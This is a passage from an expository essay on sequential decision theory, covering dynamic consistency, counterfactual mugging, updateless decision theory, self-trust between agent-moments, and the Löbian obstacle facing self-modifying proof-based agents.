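| DC3: If an agent may choose a plan at the start, it may choose the rest of the plan after doing the first part | Holds | Fails |
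| DC4: If a plan looks best to an agent sure of following it, so does each act in the plan after the earlier acts | Holds, apart from the same odd cases | Same |

The game with the coin is a counterexample to DC1 for best-equilibrium CDT, but not for a permissive agent, which may toss the coin and then bet on "wrong", as planned.

DC2 fails because some plans have the highest expected utility only while the agent doesn't expect to follow them. While the agent expects to take one box, taking two boxes and betting on "wrong" looks like the best plan. Once it has taken two boxes, it knows that the predictor expected this and that betting on "wrong" will lose $25.

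Permissive CDT satisfies DC3 because a stable plan is at least as good at the start as every alternative, including those that begin with the same steps. After taking those steps, the agent has only the alternatives that share them left, and it has learned nothing it wasn't already taking for granted.

Under best-equilibrium CDT, an agent can abandon its best plan even if its preferences stay constant. Suppose an agent can press two buttons, one after the other, and a predictor has already forecast what it will do. If the predictor expected it to press only the first, it gets $15 for pressing neither and $12 for anything else. If the predictor expected something different, it gets $10 for pressing both and nothing otherwise. At the start, pressing both is the only stable plan. Pressing only the first is unstable, because an agent sure of doing so would see that pressing neither pays $15.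 After the first press, pressing neither is no longer possible, so pressing only the first becomes stable. The agent then abandons its plan to press both, because it expects $12 from leaving the second button alone and only $10 from the original plan.

Schwarz proves DC4 with two extra assumptions. The first is that the agent is always sure what it would do after each act open to it now. This assumption fails if two later options might be equally good and the agent can't tell which it would pick. The second, which Schwarz admits is debatable, is that an agent certain that it will follow the plan is also certain that it would do the rest of the plan if it took the next step.

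### Paying to swap boxes

Being predictable was profitable in the coin game, but Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* describes an agent that loses by being predictable. There are three boxes, and their contents depend on which one the predictor expected the agent to end up with. A minus sign means the box contains a bill the agent must pay.

| Predicted final box | In A | In B | In C |
|---|---|---|---|
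| A | $0 | $100 | −$100 |
| B | −$100 | $0 | $100 |
| C | $100 | −$100 | $0 |

The agent picks a box. It may then keep it, or pay $60 to exchange A for B, B for C, or C for A. Suppose it picked A and the predictor is never wrong. If the predictor expected an exchange, A contains the bill and B is empty, so exchanging loses $60 while keeping A would lose $100. If the predictor expected the agent to keep A, A is empty and B contains $100, so exchanging gains $40 while keeping A would gain nothing. If x is the probability that the agent will keep A, keeping is worth 100x − 100 and exchanging is worth 100x − 60, so exchanging is $40 better for every x.

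The boxes are arranged in a circle, so the same reasoning applies to B and C. Whichever box the agent picks, it pays $60 and ends up with an empty one that it could have picked for free at the start. If the predictor is right only 80 percent of the time, exchanging is still better by $10, and the agent still loses $60 on average.

In a comment on Schwarz's post, Gallow offered this as a counterexample to DC3 and DC4. No plan to pay for an exchange can be worth choosing, because picking the final box directly is always $60 better. So if any plan is worth choosing, it involves keeping a box, and the agent will not keep it. Schwarz replied that the agent can't rationally choose any of the plans, because an agent sure of keeping A would wish it had B. It can only stay undecided, and then something other than a rational choice will settle which box it takes. If the agent could pick at random,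 it could choose a plan to do so and keep the box it got. It would abandon that plan as soon as it saw which box it had, but that would be new information, which Schwarz's principles exclude. This reply protects the principles, but the agent still ends up $60 poorer, and Schwarz conceded that the case remained worrying.

They also disagree about what has gone wrong. Gallow calls it a tragedy of the commons within one person, in which each agent-moment acts rationally but together they do badly because none can bind the others. In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz objects that a tragedy of the commons needs conflicting interests, and here every agent-moment wants to maximize the same total. He thinks the game is rigged against followers of CDT, as Newcomb's problem is. An onlooker who could see into the boxes would notice that an agent about to exchange its box always starts with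 the one containing the bill, while an agent that won't pay starts with an empty one. Schwarz seems right that the interests don't conflict. But the agent has no reason to prefer one box to another, so paying $60 to exchange whichever it picked is hard to see as anything but a mistake.

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a simpler way to take the agent's money. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each and will sell at most one. A reliable predictor has put $3 in each box that it expected the agent not to buy. Since the agent can't buy both, there must be at least one box that it thinks it is at most 50 percent likely to buy. That box seems to contain at least $1.50 on average, so the agent buys it, and usually finds it empty. An agent that foresees this will pay 20 cents beforehand to avoid the offer, although it could simply refuse both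 boxes when the time came. On Schwarz's version of CDT, the agent must stay undecided, because if it were sure of buying a box, it would expect that box to be empty, and if it were sure of refusing both, it would expect $3 in each. If the predictor can't foresee how the indecision will end, the agent makes a profit on average and should not pay the 20 cents. Schwarz finds it acceptable to pay if the agent knows that it is inclined to buy.

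### Paying not to know

Evidential decision theory also has problems, which begin when the agent learns something. Gallow retells a case from the philosopher Ian Wells. A woman must choose between boxes L and M on behalf of an orphan, Oliver, and wants only to get him as much money as she can. A predictor who is right 90 percent of the time has predicted her choice. If the prediction was L, there is $100 in L and $110 in M. If it was M, there is nothing in L and $10 in M. Reasoning evidentially, she expects $90 from L and $20 from M, so she plans to choose L.

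Oliver has looked inside, and the organisers will let him tell her what he saw. Whatever he says, M will turn out to contain $10 more, and she will choose it. She can foresee this, but she now values ending up with M at only $20. She would therefore give up $60 of Oliver's money to keep him quiet, since $90 − $60 = $30 is more than $20. *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) gives another dynamic case in which evidentialists predictably do worse than causalists. So we can't tell which of the two theories is wrong from losses over a series of choices alone.

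Followers of both theories revise their probabilities when they learn something and then choose by the new ones. Most of the time this does no harm to a plan. The value of a plan is an average over the things the agent might observe:

Value of plan = sum over observations of P(observation) × (value of plan given that observation)

If the agent's act after each observation affects only that observation's term of the sum, it can find the best plan by choosing the best act for each observation separately. It then chooses the same acts whether it plans ahead or waits until it has made an observation. The acts can differ when its response to one observation also affects what happens to it after a different one.

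### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) introduced the standard example, which *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses with smaller sums. A perfectly reliable and honest predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega works out whether the agent would have paid after heads, and gives it $100 if so.

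| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | −$10 | $100 | $45 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, the agent would want to be one that pays, and would pay up to $45 to make sure it was. Nesov suggests a contract under which it would forfeit a large sum if it refused. But the agent first hears of the game when Omega tells it that the coin has landed heads. From then on, paying means losing $10 for nothing. An agent that updates on this will refuse, whether it reasons causally or evidentially. Its goal is still to have as much money as possible, but it now assigns zero probability to tails, the only outcome in which the policy benefits it.

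An updateless agent pays because it evaluates its answer with the probabilities it had before the toss. It still knows that the coin landed heads, since it needs to know this to know that Omega is asking. This resembles resolute choice, except that a resolute agent carries out a plan it made, whereas an updateless agent follows the plan it would have made, even if it never thought about the matter before.

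The computer scientist Wei Dai turned this idea into updateless decision theory, or UDT, in 2009. An ordinary agent that observes o picks the act with the highest expected utility given both the act and o. As the LessWrong entry *updateless decision theory* explains, the earliest version of UDT just leaves o out of the condition. In the notation of Demski and colleagues, with π\* for the agent's actual policy and u for its utility:

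UDT 1.0: π\*(o) = the act a that maximises E(u | π\*(o) = a)

The expectation E uses the agent's original probabilities. In counterfactual mugging, the observation is that Omega is asking for $10. The expected utility is ½ × (−10) + ½ × 100 = 45 given that the agent pays on observing this, and 0 given that it refuses.

The same method lets an agent make credible threats. An updating agent may want to deter an attack by threatening retaliation that would also harm the agent itself, but once the attack has come, retaliating no longer serves any purpose. An updateless agent will retaliate if it would have wanted to commit to doing so beforehand. Whether this is an advantage depends on how often the threats fail.

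### Should the agent pay?

The obvious objection to paying is that the agent gets nothing for its $10. Some readers of Nesov's post answered that if the coin had landed tails, an agent that refuses would wish it were one that pays, and that the only way to be such an agent is to pay when asked. Critics of drinking Kavka's toxin would say that this confuses a useful disposition with a rational act. Their case is stronger here than it was against the toxin, because the man who drinks it has his million and so passes Gauthier's test of doing better than he would have done with no commitment. The agent that pays Omega is $10 worse off than it would have been without the policy, so it fails the test, and someone who accepts everything Gauthier wrote about commitments can still refuse to pay.

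Defenders of paying can reply that Gauthier's test comes too late, after the agent knows which branch it is in. But then the dispute is about whether an agent should choose from its standpoint before or after it learns this. The calculation that gives $45 doesn't settle that dispute, because it is made from the earlier standpoint.

Another reader imagined a rival predictor, No-mega, who rewards exactly those agents that would refuse Omega. Suppose No-mega pays them $100, and the agent initially gives probability p to meeting No-mega and 1 − p to playing Omega's game. A policy of paying Omega is worth 45(1 − p), and a policy of refusing is worth 100p, so paying is better only if p is less than 9/29, or about 31 percent. The agent can include No-mega in its calculation, so the example doesn't refute updateless choice, but it shows how much that choice depends on the original probabilities.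 Even when the agent is facing Omega and knows that No-mega isn't there, it must still consider how likely it once was to meet each of them. One commenter thought it plainly wrong to use an old probability when a newer one is available.

Raising the stakes makes the policy look worse. In one variation, Omega explains that if the coin had landed the other way, it would have revealed how to build a safe superhuman intelligence, but as things are it asks the agent to kill 15 people. If the unrealised benefit is large enough, the updateless agent kills them. (Another commenter pointed out that anyone who seems to be hearing this from Omega has probably gone mad, which is good advice but avoids the question.)

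Demski and colleagues, who favour updateless choice, worry most about agents whose original probabilities are bad. A real agent cannot work out all the consequences of its beliefs, and before it has done much thinking, its opinions may be close to arbitrary. If it always did what it would have wanted to commit to at that stage, it would keep acting on its early mistakes forever.

They look for a way out in a further version of the game. Omega's coin now has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the agent watches some practice tosses before the real one. What it should do depends on how Omega makes its prediction:

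- Omega may consider only what the agent would do after the practice tosses it actually saw. If h is the probability of heads in the light of those tosses, paying is worth −10h + 100(1 − h), so the agent should pay if h is below 10/11. After nine heads in nine tosses, h is exactly 10/11, and after a tenth head the agent should refuse.
- Omega may instead average over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, and give it the $100 with a probability equal to its overall chance of paying. The practice tosses then make no difference. Tails had a probability of 1/2 to begin with, so a policy of paying after some particular series of tosses brings in $50 for every $10, at most, that it costs.

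In the first version, an updateless agent learns from the practice tosses as an ordinary agent would, and ignores evidence only where Omega does. Demski and colleagues would like an agent to treat the results of its own thinking the same way, acting as if it had updated on them whenever that helps. They have not yet found a way to build such an agent.

### Green or red

Updateless choice is supposed to remove the need for commitments, since the agent already does what it would have committed to. UDT 1.0 does not fully remove that need, because the agent chooses one act at a time.

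In an example from Demski and colleagues, an agent must press a green or a red button. The experimenter then erases its memory of the press, tells it that this is its second press, and asks it to press again. The agent knows the rules throughout. Two green presses pay $10, two red presses pay $5, and one of each pays nothing.

Suppose that, while deciding on one press, the agent gives probability q to the other press being green, whatever it does now. Green is then worth 10q and red is worth 5(1 − q). Green is better only if

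10q > 5(1 − q), which means q > 1/3.

If q is 0.2, green has an expected value of $2 and red $4, so UDT 1.0 presses red. If it reasons the same way both times, it gets $5. Its doubt that the other press would be green turns out to be correct, and neither agent-moment could have done better by changing its press alone. Both agent-moments want the same $10, so the case involves no temptation or bad news.

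Wei Dai noticed this kind of failure and changed the rule in 2010, so that the agent chooses its whole policy together:

UDT 1.1: π\* = the policy π that maximises E(u | π\* = π)

The agent makes two possible observations, "first time" and "second time", so it has four policies:

| First press | Second press | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Green | $10 |
| Red | Red | $5 |
| Green | Red | $0 |
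| Red | Green | $0 |

UDT 1.1 picks the top row. The probability q no longer appears in the calculation, because each policy fixes both presses. UDT 1.0 conditions only on what it does after *one* observation and has to guess the other press, so whether it presses green depends on that guess.

The agent may well guess right. If it thinks its two presses are likely to match, pressing green is evidence that the other press is green. If they match with probability 0.9 whichever button it presses, green has an expected value of $9 and red $4.50. If the experimenter never told the agent which press it was making, both presses would be responses to the same observation, so UDT 1.0 would choose both together and press green. Memory would also help, because an agent that remembered pressing green would press green again and, knowing this, would press green the first time.

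The drawback of UDT 1.1 is the amount of computation it requires, because the number of possible policies grows so quickly. Demski and colleagues do not think anyone could build a powerful agent that uses one enormous calculation to settle all its responses in advance. A realistic agent has to do some new thinking in each situation it reaches, and until then it must rely on later agent-moments whose choices it hasn't worked out.

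### Distrust that turns out to be correct

*Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* (2026), an essay written under Richard Ngo's supervision, studies this kind of reliance in a simple model where an agent is a series of agent-moments. Each agent-moment sees the choices made so far, has beliefs about what its successors will do, and makes one choice. They all agree on how valuable each choice is and discount the future exponentially, so their preferences never reverse. The agent is *locally rational* if every agent-moment makes the choice that maximises the total reward, given its beliefs about the others.

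An agent with constant preferences can still do badly forever. Suppose that each day it can follow a good routine worth 3, a harsh routine worth 2, or no routine, worth 0, and that the discount factor is 0.9. Each agent-moment follows the harsh routine if all the earlier ones did. Otherwise, it follows no routine.

| Choice today | What follows | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh routine | Harsh routine every day | 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20 |
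| Good routine | No routine ever again | 3 |
| Good routine, if trust were possible | Good routine every day | 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30 |

An agent-moment that believes one relaxed day would ruin everything is right, because its successors would give up after such a day. It therefore sticks to the harsh routine, and its successors do the same.

The essay itself doubts that later agent-moments would really give up. An agent-moment that found its predecessor had relaxed could follow the good routine and get 3 today instead of nothing. So the distrust depends on a threat that a sensible successor wouldn't carry out. One can prove this for the example. Let L be the lowest total the agent could face after any history of choices. By following the good routine today, it gets at least 3 + 0.9L. If every agent-moment chose its best option after *every* history, and foresaw that the others would too, then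 L would be at least 3 + 0.9L, and therefore at least 30, which rules out the harsh routine. In the red-button example, pressing red is harder to rule out, because it is the best response to an expected red press and needs no threat.

The essay does not rule out such threats altogether, since people do punish others, and themselves, when it no longer does any good. One of its characters, Dean, thinks of himself as hard-working. He would get more done if he went to bed early, but he doesn't trust himself to use the rest to work tomorrow, so he stays up working tonight. Another character, Charlie, looks the same from outside, but she trusts her later selves well enough. She stays up because she would feel guilty about going to bed after an unproductive day, and being tired makes the next day unproductive too.

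An agent can also distrust her past self. *On Defecting On Yourself* describes someone who fears poisoned food and tests every meal. Each test is little trouble, but a lifetime of them is a lot. She would most like to test this meal and then stop, but testing it gives her later self no reason to believe that this was the last time, so the only stable patterns are to test always or never.

### Does an identity solve the problem?

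People seldom work out what their later selves will believe about each other. According to *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria*, they rely on an identity instead. A recovering alcoholic refuses a drink because she is sober now and drinking would put in doubt who she is, not because she has calculated how it would affect her future predictions of herself. Her identity works as a clear line that each agent-moment can see and expects the others to respect.

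The essay conjectures that, for some classes of locally rational agents, all the agent-moments can be seen as respecting a shared identity. The agent-moments could then rely on that identity without reasoning about one another. In the simplest case, the identity would be an intention to repeat a fixed sequence of choices, like a weekly routine. The essay does not prove the conjecture or state it exactly, and it lists what is missing, including a fuller account of what agent-moments believe about each other's beliefs.

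If true, the conjecture would explain how an agent avoids endless calculation, but not how it avoids a bad pattern. The essay acknowledges that the agent with the harsh routine also has an identity, since it thinks of itself as something that falls apart if it relaxes. An agent that thinks of itself as a red-presser will get $5 just as dependably as a green-presser gets $10.

### Trust that an agent earns

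The psychologist George Ainslie gives self-prediction a larger role. In the essay's summary of his account, willpower is a bargain between a person's successive selves. Someone who has resisted a temptation can predict that she will resist it again, which makes resisting more worthwhile, while someone who has given in expects to do so again and stops trying.

His theory concerns people whose preferences shift, and the bargain can keep those preferences stable. Suppose a drink is worth 3 to a woman tonight, and abstaining would bring her 4 later, which she values now at half, or 2. If she considers only tonight, she drinks. Now suppose she will make the same choice on the next three nights as she does tonight. On each of those nights, abstaining is better by 1, which counts as 0.5 now. Abstaining is then worth 2 + 1.5 = 3.5, so she abstains. A single lapse therefore loses her more than one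 night's benefit, because it changes what she expects to do on all the later nights.

In 2004, the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole explored when an agent can learn to trust its own commitments. Such learning can mislead even a reliable agent. Suppose a man thinks he is equally likely to be strong-willed, keeping 90 percent of his resolutions, or weak-willed, keeping 30 percent. At first he expects to keep a resolution with probability 0.6. This rises to 0.75 if he keeps one and falls to 0.375 if he breaks one. If a resolution is worth making only when he thinks he is at least 50 percent likely to keep it, he will make no more after a first failure, and so will get no more evidence. One strong-willed man in ten would break his first resolution and stop there, and unlike the agent that presses red, he would be wrong about himself.

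In a 2025 model by de Font-Reaulx, an agent's "night" self tries to build a reputation by carrying out what its "day" self decided. The essay notes that this reputation matters only if the same two selves return every day, which is a weakness because the model is meant to describe a succession of different selves.

### Reasoning as a team

In all these accounts, each agent-moment asks what it should do given what the others will do. Gold (2013), in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Self-Control*, treats a person as a team made up of her successive selves, and thinks each self can instead ask "What should *we* do?" Economists had already proposed that members of a group sometimes reason this way, with each member working out which combination of acts would be best for the group and then doing her own part.

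Her main example is a smoker, whose problem she compares to pollution. Suppose a day without cigarettes makes that day's self worse off by 1 unit and produces benefits worth 3 units, spread evenly over ten days. The self that abstains gets only 0.3 units in return, so it will smoke if it considers only its own day. If all ten abstain, each ends up 2 units better off than if all had smoked. A self that cares somewhat about the other days may still smoke if it gives its own day extra weight. Asking what the person should do over the ten days would change the choice to abstaining.

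An agent who applies team reasoning to the buttons lists the four combinations, finds that pressing green both times is best, and concludes that she should press green now. This is very close to UDT 1.1, except that Gold is describing something people do only some of the time. To reason as a team, a person has to see the problem as one for herself over time. She can know that she will exist tomorrow and still not think of it while she reaches for a cigarette. Temptation makes it harder to see the problem this way, because it draws her attention to how her present and later interests differ.

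There is some evidence for this. Gold cites experiments by the psychologist Daniel Bartels and colleagues in which people who felt more connected to their future selves were more willing to wait for a larger reward, and strengthening that feeling made people more patient. But she points out that feeling connected might only make people care more about their future selves, without leading them to reason as a team.

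Gold also disagrees with Ainslie about what self-control requires. She reads him as saying that a person's long-range interest requires the same act every time. In her account, a team of daily selves can choose any combination of acts, so if the best plan for the ten days includes one cigarette at a wedding, smoking it is not a lapse. But such a plan is harder for an agent that has to judge its own record, because the next day's self must be able to tell the planned cigarette from a failure.

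A team reasoner may also have to allow for members who aren't reasoning as a team. Suppose an agent at the buttons thinks there is a probability t that its other agent-moment will ask what they should do together, and that it will otherwise press red. Then, as before, the agent should press green only if t is greater than 1/3.

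## Can an agent prove that its future decisions will be sound?

If the agent at the buttons could prove what its other agent-moment will do, it would not have to estimate it. Suppose an agent is a program that can read its own source code and the code of any program it might turn itself into. It then has everything that determines how its successor will choose, except what the successor will observe. Mathematicians prove facts about programs, so it seems the agent should be able to prove that its successor will choose well, and then rely on the successor's choices.

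In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. They found that the most straightforward design cannot do this because of a theorem that limits what a proof system can prove about itself.

### An agent that needs a proof

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a simple agent of this kind. It has a default action for every observation, such as doing nothing. A clever component that nobody fully trusts may suggest a different action, but it must supply a proof that the suggestion has at least as much expected utility as the default. The agent checks the proof and takes the suggested action if the proof is valid. Otherwise, it takes the default. As long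 as whatever the agent can prove is true, it should never do worse than the default, however bad the suggestions are.

A proof here means one in a formal theory, a set of axioms and rules so exact that a computer can check every step. Peano arithmetic (PA) is a theory of the whole numbers, and ZFC is the standard theory of sets, in which one can state nearly all of mathematics. A theory is consistent if it does not prove a contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger condition, since a theory can prove something false without contradicting itself.

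One can encode proofs as numbers, so a theory of arithmetic can express claims about proofs, including its own. For a theory T, let □φ stand for "T proves φ". The claim that T is right about φ if it proves φ is then

□φ → φ

### Löb's theorem

One might expect a sound theory to prove this for every φ, but it cannot. If φ is the false sentence 0 = 1, then □φ → φ amounts to "T does not prove that 0 = 1", which means that T is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out a proof of that in any consistent theory that includes enough arithmetic. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb extended the result to every sentence:

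If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that a proof system can prove "if this system proves S, then S" only when it can already prove S. For example, PA proves "if PA proves that 17 is prime, then 17 is prime", but only because it proves that 17 is prime.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself. Gödel's methods let us construct ψ so that T proves it equivalent to □ψ → φ, or "if T proves this sentence, then φ". Suppose T proves □φ → φ.

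1. If T proves ψ, it also proves □ψ → φ, which is equivalent to ψ.
2. If T proves ψ, it also proves □ψ, because checking a proof is a calculation that T can reproduce.
3. So if T proves ψ, it proves φ.
4. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
5. Since T also proves □φ → φ, it proves □ψ → φ.
6. That is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ.
7. By step 3, T proves φ.

### Why an agent cannot approve its equal

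Now suppose the agent is deciding whether to hand over to a successor that uses the same theory T and follows the same rule. A person would approve the successor by a short argument:

1. The successor will take either the default action or an action that it has proved in T to be at least as good as the default.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So whatever the successor does will be at least as good as the default.

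The agent has to give this argument in T. It can establish the first step by reading the successor's code. But the second step requires □φ → φ for every action b that the successor might take, where φ is "action b is at least as good as the default". By Löb's theorem, T proves □φ → φ for a particular b only if it proves φ itself. The agent would therefore have to evaluate every action the successor might take, which would leave little point in having a successor that thinks for itself. This difficulty is called the Löbian obstacle.

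Adding the second step to T as an axiom makes things worse, because T would then prove that 0 = 1 and that every action, including the disastrous ones, is at least as good as the default.

Even an agent that leaves its code alone faces the same obstacle, because it will be its own successor at the next step. *Vingean Reflection*, a post about open problems in this area, points out that most agents of this kind with a strict safety requirement want to destroy themselves, because they cannot prove that they will be safe in the future.

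The obstacle also affects the Gödel machine, a design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is better than carrying on. Fallenstein and Soares point out that such a machine cannot show that a copy using the same theory is safe. It also has trouble proving that any rewrite is strictly better than carrying on, because it cannot prove that its theory is consistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the machine's future self might accept a faulty proof and happen to adopt the best possible policy.

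### Acting on an unseen proof

The obstacle arises even when the successor only proves theorems. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, imagines a machine that may perform some action once it has verified a sentence A. It builds an assistant that uses the same theory, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine can conclude that A is provable (□A), but not A itself. It has to fetch the proof and check it line by line, though it can already predict that the check will succeed. The same problem arises without an assistant if the machine has a short proof that a proof of A exists, but the proof of A is too long for anyone to write out. *Vingean Reflection* adds the case of an agent that runs out of memory and records a theorem in a notebook. A week later, the agent can conclude from the notebook only that it once proved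 the theorem.

A simple remedy is to let the machine act on □A in any way it could act on A. The machine still doesn't infer A, but it acts as if it had. This works for the assistant, the long proof and the notebook. It doesn't help a machine that has proved "A or □A" but can't prove either part, even though A seems to be true in both cases.

Weaver therefore adds the notion of assertibility to the theory. A sentence is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for it, whether or not that justification is a proof in one particular theory. His axioms allow the machine to infer "A is assertible" from A, but not A from "A is assertible", so Löb's theorem causes no problem. The enlarged theory proves that all its own theorems are assertible. If the machine may act on any sentence it has shown to be assertible, it can act on "A or □A", because A is assertible either way.

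This solution works well for an assistant that only thinks. The problem is harder for a successor that acts, because the machine must approve in advance every judgement the successor might make, not just one it has already received. Weaver suggests that one could avoid the problem by not letting the assistant act, or by restricting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. But then the machine cannot delegate its decisions, which was the purpose of having a successor.

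### Successors that can prove less

An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms stating that everything T₀ proves is true, let T₂ be built from T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can give the short argument for a successor that uses T₆, because T₇ proves that everything T₆ proves is true. That successor can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the agent uses T₀ and can no longer approve any successor by this argument. Starting at T₁₀₀₀ would only postpone this, and each version of the agent can prove less than the one before.

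To go on forever, the agents need an endless sequence of theories, each of which proves that the next is right. This sounds impossible, like counting down forever through the whole numbers, but Weaver's own construction shows how a theory can allow it. Each agent in the series acts when it can prove that its action makes success assertible a certain number of times over (assertible that it is assertible, and so on). Trusting a successor uses up one of these steps, so the numbers must satisfy

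κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, κ₃ = κ₄ + 1, …

For ten agents, one can set κ₁ = 10, κ₂ = 9 and so on down to κ₁₀ = 1. No ordinary numbers satisfy the whole infinite list of equations, but any one proof uses only finitely many of them, and there are always numbers that satisfy those. So no proof can derive a contradiction from the equations. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as some unspecified, very large number. He admits this solution is strange, and suspects that any solution to the problem in its present form will be too.

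Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had already found an infinite sequence of theories in which each proves the next one sound. All of them extend PA, so the agents never fall below a fixed level of ability. But Fallenstein (2013) points out in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that these theories are consistent but unsound, meaning that they prove some false statements.

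In *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, Łełyk and Walsh (2025) report a theorem implying that no other choice of theories would have avoided this. The theorem concerns 2-consistency, which is stronger than consistency but weaker than soundness, and rules out certain false theorems. No computer program can list an endless sequence of sufficiently strong 2-consistent theories in which each proves the 2-consistency of the next. Sound theories are 2-consistent, and a theory that proves the next one sound also proves it 2-consistent. So if a program lists an endless sequence of sufficiently strong theories in which each proves the next one sound, some of them must be unsound.

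Fallenstein, in joint work with Paul Christiano, avoids this with a sequence of sound theories, each of which proves only that the next is consistent. Fallenstein and Soares use a sequence like this to let agents trust their successors about statements of the form "for every number n, such-and-such holds", where a computer can check each case. An example is "at no step does the agent destroy the world". Such an agent can approve successors indefinitely. But "at some step the agent achieves its goal" does not have this form, because no finite check can show that it is false.

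### The procrastination paradox

It matters whether an agent's goal is to avoid a disaster at every step or to succeed at some step. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is to press a certain button at some time, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing, it will be in the same situation at the next step, with the same code. Pressing is the default, so the agent does nothing only if it can prove that doing nothing is just as good.

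Let Pₜ be the statement that the agent presses the button at step t or later. At step 1, the agent reasons as follows:

1. At step 2, I will either press the button or have a proof of P₃.
2. If I press it, P₂ is true.
3. If I have a proof of P₃, then P₃ is true, because whatever I prove is true. If P₃ is true, so is P₂.
4. So P₂ is true in both cases, and I need not press the button now.

The agent does nothing. At step 2 it reasons the same way about step 3, and so on. It never presses the button, even though it proves at every step that it will press it later.

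The trouble comes from the third line, which uses □P₃ → P₃, where □ means provability in the agent's own theory. The agent needed this same form of self-trust to approve an equal successor. By Löb's theorem, if the agent's theory proves □φ → φ, it also proves φ, whether or not φ is true. The argument resembles a proof by induction without a base case, since the task can be deferred at every step and never done.

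The same thing happens with Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's endless sequence of theories, in which each agent trusts the next agent's theory but not its own. Each agent can therefore leave the button to the next, and all of them do. The theories can be consistent even though they all prove that someone will press the button, because a calculation can show only that nobody has pressed it by a particular step. That doesn't contradict the prediction that somebody will press it later.

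An agent with a sound theory cannot procrastinate forever, because it leaves the button alone only after proving that it will press it later, and everything it proves is true. An agent that uses plain ZFC can't prove that its successor's proofs are right, so the argument fails at the third line and the agent presses the button immediately. Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. The same inability that prevents the agent from delegating also prevents it from relying on a later press that never happens.

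Changing the goal also helps. If the agent has to press the button by step 100, it may still put this off for the first 99 steps, but it will press the button at step 100 because it has no later step to rely on. If the value of pressing the button shrinks by a tenth with each step of delay, the agent presses immediately, because that is worth 1 and waiting is worth at most 0.9. The original goal is unusual because pressing the button is worth 1 however late it happens, so the agent loses nothing by waiting one more step, but it gets 0 if it waits forever.

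### Satan's Apple

*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* describes a family of problems like this, in which each choice in an endless series looks sensible but the whole series is far worse than any finite part of it would suggest. Its main example comes from *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003). Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces, and Eve may take as many as she likes. If she takes infinitely many, God will expel her from the Garden of Eden. She wants above all to stay, and after that to have as much apple as possible. Satan advises her to consider one piece at a time.

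| Other pieces Eve takes | If she takes this piece | If she refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many | Stays, with more apple | Stays, with less apple |
| Infinitely many | Leaves, with more apple | Leaves, with less apple |

Taking the piece is better in both rows. The same is true of every other piece, so Eve takes them all and has to leave.

Suppose first that Eve chooses all her pieces together. Arntzenius and colleagues reply that Satan's argument is then invalid. It resembles a good argument about clothes: if your green trousers go better than your other trousers with anything else you might wear, you should choose an outfit that includes them. The clothes argument works because there are finitely many outfits, so at least one is best, and any outfit without the green trousers could be improved. Eve has no best selection, because she can improve any finite selection by adding a piece.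 She should pick some large finite number and accept that a larger one would have been slightly better.

Suppose she has to decide about the pieces one at a time, faster and faster so that she finishes within an hour. Whether she should take a piece then depends on how that choice affects the later ones. If taking the first piece would lead her to take all the rest, and refusing it would lead her to refuse them, she should refuse it. If she can bind herself irrevocably to taking a million pieces and no more, she should do that or something like it. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that if she cannot bind herself, and is always sure that her present choice will not influence the later ones, she is rationally *required* to take every piece, and so to get herself expelled.

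Planning to stop after a million pieces doesn't help. After the millionth, one more piece will still give her more apple, and she will still believe that taking it makes no difference to what she does afterwards. Even a very reliable ability to stick to her plan might not be enough. If she had an independent chance of one in ten million of giving in at each later piece, she would almost certainly give in infinitely often.

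To make this easier to accept, Arntzenius and colleagues replace Eve with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each of whom decides about one piece on her behalf. Adviser 37 cannot affect what the others do, and whatever they decide, Eve is better off if he takes piece 37. Neither he nor any other adviser makes a mistake. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that some rational agents suffer because they cannot bind themselves, not because they are irrational. Since Eve only ever faces one decision at a time, they reject the idea that her choices could be irrational as a whole when each one is rational.

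The advisers could do better by asking what they should do as a team, but they would also have to agree beforehand on an arbitrary number at which to stop, because no combination of their choices is best. In the case of the red and green buttons there was a best combination, so each agent-moment could work it out and do its part. An adviser who reasons evidentially and thinks the others are like him may take his own refusal as a sign that they will refuse too. Arntzenius and colleagues, who are causal decision theorists, do not accept this as a reason to refuse.

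### Is anyone making a mistake?

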